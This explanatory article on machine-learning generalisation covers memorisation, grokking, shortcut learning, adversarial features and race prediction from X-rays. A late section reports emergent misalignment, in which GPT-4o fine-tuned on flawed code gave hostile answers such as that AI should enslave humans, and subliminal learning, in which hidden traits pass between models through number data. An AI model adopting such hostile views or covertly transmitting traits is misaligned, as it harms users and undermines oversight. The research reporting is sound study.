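The passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. In one model with 20 million parameters, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. Otherwise, a model's ability to reproduce a passage was poor evidence that it had memorised it. With enough training text, the models completed training passages word for word about as often as they did passages they had never seen.

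### Why another study found a much lower capacity

Song and Ye (2026) adapted the same method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Their set-up differed in several ways that would lower the result.

Their models had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Each example was four random tokens with one random label, and only the label counted, so an example could contribute at most 6.8 bits instead of 704. The network may also have to use some of its parameters to tell thousands of random inputs apart, which the measurement doesn't count. Training included strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Practitioners use both to discourage memorising.

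The two figures need not conflict, because they describe what certain models stored under certain training conditions, not the most that the design could hold. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues alone, capacity ranged from 2.86 to 4.23 bits per parameter, depending on the model's shape and numerical precision. Neither study shows how much each difference in set-up contributes to the gap between 0.785 and 3.6. Anyone who applies either rate to another model is assuming that its training was similar.

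### Grokking

Morris and colleagues use "grokking" for the shift from memorising to general patterns, which they saw by comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the word in *Grokking* for a change within a single training run, in which a network's accuracy on new cases jumps long after it has fitted its training data.

Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 5 ÷ 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible divisions and used the rest for validation. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 34 comes after 33.

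Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. Validation loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it started to fall again, so early stopping would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network sees. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rise almost together. In a similar task, combining rearrangements of five objects, each percentage point less training data added 40 to 50 per cent to the median time to generalise when the network saw around 25 to 30 per cent of the table. The networks never grokked some tables within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised their training examples and found no pattern, even with 95 per cent of the table.

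The network had enough room to memorise all its training answers, so lack of space did not force it to find the rule for division. The 4,656 answers carry about 6.6 bits each, or 31,000 bits in all. The network had some 400,000 parameters, which could hold 1.4 million bits at the higher of the two rates above and 314,000 at the lower one.

### Why the jump comes late

In most explanations of grokking, the network learns a memorising solution quickly and a general one slowly. The explanations differ on what drives the slower learning.

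One explanation relies on weight decay. According to Song and Ye, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network develops both a memorising mechanism and a general one. The general one develops more slowly but can perform the task with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually favours it. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. But their million-step run used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

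Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the overall size of the parameters. As that size grows, the training loss falls and then stays low, in an L shape, while the test loss falls and then rises again, in a U shape. A network that starts with large parameters can therefore fit its training data almost at once, but it does well on new cases only after its parameters slowly shrink to the range where the test loss is low. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks, which is good evidence that the starting size matters.

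Other researchers emphasise features, the properties of the input that a network represents internally. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues argue that a network may first fit its data using the more or less random features it started with, and only later develop features that suit the task. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside a network that had grokked, and found that the algorithm began to form before test accuracy improved. The jump in test accuracy can therefore be much more sudden than the learning that produces it.

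Grokking doesn't require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs. An explanation based on how transformers work internally can therefore cover only some cases of grokking.

Song and Ye study when the delay appears by comparing how quickly networks of different sizes memorise and how quickly they learn the rule. For each size, they timed how long a network takes to fit random labels that carry as much information as the arithmetic training set, and how long it takes to reach 99 per cent accuracy on unseen divisions. Larger models were faster at both, but memorising sped up more. Small models learned the rule before they had time to memorise the training set, even when they had the capacity to memorise all of it, so they generalised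 without a delay, whereas larger models memorised first and generalised later.

They repeated this for ten prime numbers instead of just 97. The model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988, though grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than predicted. Their lenient definition of grokking includes any delay, provided that all ten runs at a given size show one, and at some sizes the shortest delay was a single pass through the training data. Comparing the two times helps predict which models will have a delay, but it doesn't explain why finding the rule takes as long as it does.

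### Why it can pay to store rare cases

In modular division, one rule covers every case, so a network that has found it no longer needs its stored answers. Photographs are less uniform, and a collection of bird pictures may have thousands of sparrows at feeders but only one owl seen from below. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learning method has to memorise such single cases to be as accurate as possible.

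He measures memorisation of a label by retraining:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i when trained with i) − P(correct on i when trained without i)

If networks classify the owl correctly 95 per cent of the time when trained on it and 20 per cent of the time when not, its score is the difference, 0.75. Unlike the count in bits, this score covers only the label, and it describes a training method rather than one finished model.

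Suppose there are 50,000 training photographs of many types, and one type appears only once. If its true frequency is about one in 50,000, then about one in every 50,000 new photographs will also be of that type, and a model that stored the label can get it right. Over thousands of such types, the gains add up. If the true frequency is one in a billion, storing the label gains almost nothing, but it does almost no harm either, since hardly any new photograph will resemble it. One photograph isn't enough to tell which frequency is the true one, so the model has to store the useless labels in order to keep the useful ones.

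For a simplified setting with correct labels, Feldman proves that on average

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected frequency of a type that appeared exactly once. He works this out for a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed pattern in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17 per cent of the examples, or 8,500, are the only one of their type. A model that guesses among ten classes gets nine-tenths of these wrong. Its error is then 0.9 × 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, above the lowest achievable error of roughly 15 per cent.

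The argument makes several assumptions about the rare cases:

- Types with a frequency of around one in n, where n is the number of training examples, must make up a substantial share of the data. If every type is either common or far rarer than that, ignoring the once-seen examples costs almost nothing.
- The rest of the data must not be enough to predict the label. If a general rule for birds already covers the owl, the model has no need to store it.
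- Storing one example must improve predictions on others of its type.
- The given label must be more likely to be correct than any other. If someone has labelled one of the thousands of sparrows as a truck, the other sparrows already indicate the right answer, and storing the wrong one can do harm.

### Testing the argument on photographs

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained between 2,000 and 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images. For any training image, they could then compare how accurately networks trained with and without it classified that image and every test image. This avoided the millions of runs needed to retrain without each example in turn.

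"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" looked for pairs of images of the same class in which training on a memorised image (one with a memorisation score of at least 0.25) raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images helped | Share of test set | Helped by only one training image |
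|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Removing the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, lowered accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Nearly all the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent. This fits the theory well, since each stored image helped with very few new ones.

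Part of that benefit is closer to leakage between the training and test sets than to learning about rare types. When the effect on a test image was above 40 percentage points, the training and test images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. Such pairs are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80 per cent of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects from different series.

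Many memorised images seem not to help the model classify other images. About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. This fits the theory, which predicts that a good learning method will memorise useless examples too. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test case.

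There is less evidence from outside image classification. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that studies of language tasks support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. It also reports that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

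Privacy research offers indirect evidence that memorising rare cases improves accuracy. To protect privacy, some training methods limit how much any one example can affect the model. Feldman cites a result on photographs of house numbers, where a model trained this way scored 82.7 per cent and the same model with ordinary training scored 92.8 per cent. These methods also add random noise, so the loss of rare cases may explain only part of the difference.

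### Memorising without overfitting

Feldman shows that the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap, if both are averaged over possible training sets. The small Inception network in the previous section was 100 per cent accurate on its training images and 86 per cent accurate on new ones, so its average score would be roughly 0.14. A gap of that size means the network has memorised a fair number of labels. It doesn't show that the network would do better on new images if it had memorised fewer, which is what overfitting implies.

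How much a network memorises and how well it generalises can also change separately within a single training run. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gave 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks on them. For the first 100 passes through the data, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled images. Between 100 and 7,000 passes it fitted the wrong labels as well, and its loss on test images rose. After that the test loss fell again, although the network still fitted the wrong labels. The two smaller networks ended up fitting the wrong labels about as closely, but their test loss never recovered in this way.

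Inside the largest network, the signals from wrongly labelled images gradually separated from those of correctly labelled images of the same class. Test images that the network classified correctly produced signals close to those from the correctly labelled images. The stored errors may therefore have had little influence on new images, much like the narrow bumps added to the straight line in the previous section. But separation can't be the full explanation, because the middle-sized network showed about as much of it and did not recover.

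Memorising and overfitting are different. Memorising a rare but correctly labelled image can improve accuracy on new cases, and memorising a wrong label sometimes does little harm. Counting memorised examples can't show whether a model has overfitted unless we also check its accuracy on new cases.

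## Does a good test score show which rule was learned?

A good test score is weak evidence about which rule a model uses, because very different rules can give the same answers on almost all the training and test data and differ only when conditions change.

### Same score, different rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from epidemic forecasting. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20. The two settings fit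 the early weeks equally well, including any days held back as a test. But in the model, infections peak at 23 per cent of the population if D is 5 and 58 per cent if D is 20.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The rule it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, including the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters.

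To measure the effect, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, on heavily distorted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
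|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's ordinary score was a poor guide to its score on the distorted images. Even on the ordinary test, where their overall accuracy was almost the same, two networks gave different answers for 16 per cent of the photographs on average. On ObjectNet, they gave different answers for 51 per cent.

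The seed explains only the differences between the copies. All 50 did far worse on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, so most of that drop must come from something they share, such as the training photographs or the design of the network. Changing the seed also produces only a few of the rules that would fit, so the spread in the table is a cautious estimate of how much those rules can differ. A much larger network, trained on far more images, did better on average but was still underspecified. Its copies averaged 46 per cent on the images with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

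### Wrong rules that pass the test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. They demonstrate one with training pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly, since a network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller).

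A small fully connected network trained on these pictures did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, and people expect the network to use shape only because they already know what stars and moons are. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have relied on position in this way.

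An overfitted rule does worse on the ordinary test set than on the training data, but a shortcut does well on both because the misleading cue is in both. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the cue works there too.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

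Suppose two hospitals send the same number of X-rays, and 30 per cent of the patients have pneumonia at one but only 2 per cent at the other. A network that recognises only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Calculating it separately for each hospital would give 0.5 and expose the shortcut, but someone would have to suspect that the network was relying on the hospital before thinking to split the results this way.

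Some shortcuts even raise the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so the ink carried extra information, and a network that didn't use it would probably have scored lower. Picking the model with the best test score would then mean picking one that used the shortcut. In the stars and moons example, a rule based on shape would have scored as well as one based on position, so the score couldn't be used to choose between them.

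### A working rule that people did not expect

A surprising rule can still be right. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks make these errors because they use real patterns in photographs that people don't see. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flukes caused by overfitting or by the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

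They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ from a set of allowed small changes:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition. For example, if the average of y · f(x) is 0.3 and an invisible change can always shift f by 1, the adversary can bring the average down to −0.7. The feature helps the network classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can use it to mislead the network.

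To test whether networks use such features, they built a training set in which the labels looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they picked a class at random, say "cat".
3. They changed the pixels by tiny amounts, within a fixed limit, until the network classified the picture as a cat. To a person it still looked like the same dog.
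4. They labelled the altered picture "cat".
5. They trained a new network on nothing but these altered pictures and their new labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also ran a harder version in which the new label depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled a cat and every cat a ship. They repeated both versions on a subset of ImageNet.

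| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, pictures labelled "cat" were no more likely to look like cats than the other training pictures were, so the new network could only have learned about cats from the invisible changes. It then recognised cats in unaltered photographs, so those changes must have resembled something that real photographs of cats contain. A quirk of the first network that didn't occur in real photographs wouldn't have helped on the test.

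Gabriel Goh pointed out that changing a picture to make a network label it "cat" may also make it look very slightly more like a cat, so a network could learn some of the new labels from visible features. He found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy in the random version. It can't explain the result with fixed labels, because a network that relied on the animal's appearance would have learned to call every dog a cat, and so would have got ordinary dogs wrong.

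Preetum Nakkiran raised a stronger objection by constructing adversarial examples that did not fool other networks. A new network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images, so at least some adversarial examples are quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and that networks will use them unless something in training discourages it. They also trained five kinds of network on the data with fixed labels. The kinds that did best on ordinary photographs were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network, as expected if they had learned the same features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

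People may be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did better than chance for most of the images. But they were choosing from labels they had been given, which is much easier than describing the pattern.

A rule that uses non-robust features is good for ordinary photographs, because those features do predict the label, but bad if an opponent can tamper with the images. It is hard to explain in either case. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can both make sense to people and be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does.

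### A rule that nobody could identify

Researchers could name the cue in the stars and moons example, but not when networks learned to predict race from X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believe can't be done. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. These ranges include tests on data from hospitals that had not supplied any training images.

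Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. One approach was to predict race from the suspected cause alone, without the image:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |

None of these performed nearly as well as the networks. The researchers also removed information from the images to test what the networks needed. Clipping the brightest pixels, which hides differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left it above 0.95. Filtering out everything except fine texture reduced performance only slightly. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the earlier version of the study, reports that this was true even when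 the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks trained on images from a single hospital and a single type of equipment still did well.

The information about race was also spread widely, though unevenly, across the image. In *Reading Race*, the team divided each chest X-ray into nine squares and trained networks to tell White patients from others. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that saw only one of the top three squares reached 0.87 or 0.88, while one that saw only the bottom middle square reached 0.60.

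These tests show that no single factor they examined is the whole explanation, but any of them could still be part of it. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and their combined model could use only what the hospitals had recorded. Their result also conflicts with an earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays by Jabbour and colleagues, who obtained an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the lower score resulted from how Jabbour's team reused networks trained on other data, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to those X-rays.

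Later researchers have found several cues. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced almost 300,000 chest X-rays to the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey, which destroys every shape. A model made of decision trees still predicted race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77, so some of the information lies in the overall tones of the image. This fits the finding in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that the way the images are taken influences AI recognition of race, since exposure and processing affect the tones. But networks given the full image achieve a much higher AUC.

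*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) tried to put the cues into words. It used an image-generating network to vary one visual attribute at a time, and a panel of experts to interpret the results. More visible bones made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones made it less likely. The experts thought the collarbones might reflect the direction in which the X-ray was taken, but that should have given higher collarbones the opposite effect. So they could describe this cue but not explain why it worked. Gichoya's networks also did almost as well when the brightest pixels, which include bone, were clipped. A network may use a cue when it is present but still do well without it, so finding a cue doesn't show that it is essential.

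Studies of other kinds of image suggest that networks predict race from information outside the organ of interest. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately than age or sex, did not generalise well to other institutions, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could predict race very accurately from heart MRI scans, and that removing the heart from the image made little difference. Cropping tightly around the heart lowered accuracy, and the networks responded most to fat under the skin and to flaws in the image. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes the differences between sets of X-rays in words, compared White and Asian patients and attributed the networks' success largely to non-biological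 factors.

It is still unclear how much each cue contributes to the original result. If the networks relied mainly on scanner settings, their rule would be a shortcut that would fail wherever hospitals used different settings. If they relied mainly on the body, it could be a sound rule that people hadn't expected. The high AUC is compatible with both. The good results at other hospitals are evidence against a rule that depends on one hospital's quirks, but not against one that depends on practices many hospitals share.

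The answer also matters for diagnosis. In *Reading Race*, researchers froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network already held information about race, which it had not been trained to predict. This doesn't prove that the network used the information in its diagnoses. But *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in some groups, including Black women, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists' gaps.

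Engineers can sometimes reduce such a problem even when they can't explain it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, found that cropping chest X-rays to a box around the lungs could make networks rely less on race without making them worse at diagnosis.

### Language models that learn more than their examples show

Developers usually adapt a large language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that this can also change how a model behaves well outside the task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to questions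 unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Models in two of their control groups did not change in this way. One group was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code, but with the user asking for it for a computer security class. The change apparently depended on giving flawed code to someone who hadn't asked for it and could be harmed by it, rather than on the code itself. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of this research that the altered models can still refuse directly harmful requests.

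The training examples fitted at least two rules. One was to write insecure code, and another was to behave harmfully in general. A test on new coding requests could not have shown which of these the model had learned, because a model following either rule would write insecure code.

Later experiments suggest that different models can learn the broad rule from different data sets. The same review describes fine-tuning models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with similar effects. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A single addition of the simplest possible kind was enough to produce the effect.

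Two groups of researchers investigated in 2026 whether fine-tuning could have led to the narrow rule instead. Soligo and colleagues penalised changes to the model's behaviour elsewhere, to look for ways of learning the narrow task without the broad change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of ordinary fine-tuning. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions, though some other method might still find the narrow rule. They could also predict how badly the model would answer a question after the narrow fine-tuning from its internal signals in response to that question beforehand. So the outcome seems to depend heavily on what the model was like before fine-tuning, which makes it less arbitrary than the differences between the 50 ResNets.

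A reader can see what is wrong with the examples of insecure code, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data in which nobody can see it, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to have a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that such a student may name cats as its favourite animal and even reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

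In one of Cloud's experiments, the teacher was told to love owls. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Numbers from a teacher without that instruction had no such effect. The trait generally did not transfer when the student and teacher had different base models. This is strong evidence that the numbers did not contain a hidden reference to owls, since a different model should have been able to pick that up too.

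Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the student and teacher starting from the same parameters, and a linear model shows why this matters. Suppose the student starts with parameters θ and outputs θ · x for an input x. The teacher also started at θ but has since moved by Δ, which includes the change that gave it the trait. If the student trains on the teacher's output for x with squared loss, one small step of gradient descent changes its parameters by a positive multiple of (Δ · x)x. The component of this step along Δ is proportional to (Δ · x)², which is never negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher's parameters or doesn't move, even if x has nothing to do with the trait. A student that started from different parameters could learn to match the same outputs by moving in another direction.

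Several kinds of network could learn from the altered photographs of Ilyas and colleagues, because the invisible patterns in them also occur in real images. The number sequences, by contrast, seem to pass the trait only to models closely related to the teacher.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA fine-tuning. If that is right, training all of a model's parameters should not produce it. This is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

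## Why might a rule that works have no statement a person could use?

Gichoya and colleagues never found out how their networks recognised race in X-rays. There may be a short explanation that everyone has missed, or every explanation may be too long for a person to use. In a 2021 essay for Aeon, the writer and former philosophy professor David Weinberger argued that people can't state some learned rules because the world is complex, not because the models are faulty.

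### Weinberger's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A useful model must generalise rather than overfit.
2. Learned generalisations differ from traditional rules and laws. People can understand a traditional rule, often deduce a definite answer from it, and apply it to new cases themselves. A learned rule may be unintelligible, it gives probabilities, and people can usually apply it only by running the model.
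3. Models with such rules predict well, even though developers usually give them only examples and withhold what experts already know about the subject.
4. They predict well because they pick up how huge numbers of particular facts affect one another. The world itself is therefore too intricate for rules that people can grasp or, as Weinberger puts it, "the world is the real black box".

Weinberger accepts that there are laws of nature but argues that they aren't enough to explain what happens, because even someone who knew every law would also need the countless particular facts that the laws apply to. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, has made the related point that scientific instruments used to deepen people's understanding, but many newer ones predict well in ways that people can't follow.

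Weinberger imagines a learned rule in which a pattern of veins in a retinal scan predicts arthritis, but only when 50 other factors in the patient's health record have specific values. Suppose each factor is a yes or a no. If each factor made arthritis more or less likely on its own, the rule would need 50 weights. If each of the 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples of factors also had its own effect, it would need nearly 21,000. If every combination of all 50 factors could have its own prediction, the rule would be a table with about 1.1 quadrillion entries.

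No model could learn a table like that from examples, because records from all eight billion people alive would fill less than a thousandth of one per cent of it. A model that predicts well for new patients must therefore rely on some regularity that connects different combinations, so the need to generalise limits how complicated its rule can be. This counts somewhat against Weinberger's conclusion, but a rule within that limit can still be too complicated for a person to use. A few million records might be enough to estimate 21,000 weights, which no doctor could add up in her head.

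Learned rules differ from traditional ones in being statistical and in needing a computer to apply them, but neither difference makes a rule hard to state. "Smokers are more likely to get lung cancer" is a statistical rule, and anyone can understand it. Newton's equations take only a few lines to write, but as Hooker and Hooker (2018) point out in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, nobody can solve them with a formula outside the simplest cases, so physicists have to work out the motion numerically, step by step. The remaining difference is that learned rules may be unintelligible, a claim the essay supports with an imagined case rather than evidence.

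An intricate model is also doubtful evidence of an intricate world, because some of the model's detail can come from how it was trained rather than from the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks gave different answers for many photographs, so some of the detail in each network's rule came from the seed and not from the photographs.

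Weinberger is cautious about his own argument. In *Dust Rising* (2021), a blog post about the essay, he wrote that about a dozen people had read drafts and none agreed with it entirely. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), he accepted that something may be inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet. He claimed only that a model's complexity sometimes reflects the world's complexity.

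### Do many causes mean a long rule?

A system with many interacting causes can still follow a short law. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, which constantly collide. Yet its pressure p, volume V and temperature T are related very accurately by pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. We can use this law to predict that halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure, without knowing what any molecule is doing.

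The law can be this short because pressure combines a vast number of impacts whose differences average out. For N independent contributions of similar size, the random variation in the total is roughly 1/√N of the total. With 2.5 × 10²² contributions, that is less than one part in a hundred billion. The factors in Weinberger's retinal case don't average out, because each has its own meaning and changing one can reverse what the others indicate.

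Whether a short rule exists also depends on the question. The gas law predicts pressure, but no comparable law predicts where a particular molecule will be a minute from now. The same is true of Weinberger's example, a falling coin. He points out that a perfectly accurate prediction of its fall would have to include the air that nearby pigeons stir up and the gravity of distant stars. But the formula t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity, gives a fall time of 0.55 seconds from 1.5 metres, and the pigeons hardly ever make a noticeable difference. The formula can't predict which side lands facing up, because that can depend on tiny details of the release.

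Gases therefore show that many interacting causes can still produce a short law, but not that every question has one. Short laws are likely where the details average out or have little effect, and much less likely where the details interact and each can change the answer. Many machine learning tasks, such as diagnosing one patient or recognising one face, concern a particular case rather than an average.

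### Three reasons a rule may lack a usable statement

A rule that works may have no statement that people can use for any of these reasons:

- Every accurate statement of it is too long for a person to read or carry out.
- It relies on concepts that people don't have.
- A usable statement exists, but nobody has found it.

Hooker and Hooker describe a case where a short statement exists but nobody has found it. They imagine that Newton had failed to discover the law of gravity but had machine learning to apply to his astronomical data. The trained model, they suggest, would probably have contained a mass of numerical relationships that might take hundreds of pages to print. Newton couldn't have used those pages, although the machine could. Yet gravity follows a short law, weakening with the square of the distance, so an unreadable model is not evidence that no short law exists. Newton would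 also have missed a law that carries over directly to any other solar system.

They then imagine a Martian who is comfortable with the hundreds of pages, and ask whether the Martian has an interpretable model. If so, what counts as a usable statement depends on who is reading it. People have the concept of a cat, so "there is a cat in the picture" is a short statement for them, but a description of the cat in terms of pixels would be very long. The reverse may be true of the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, because a network could represent such a pattern with a single internal signal, while people have no word for it.

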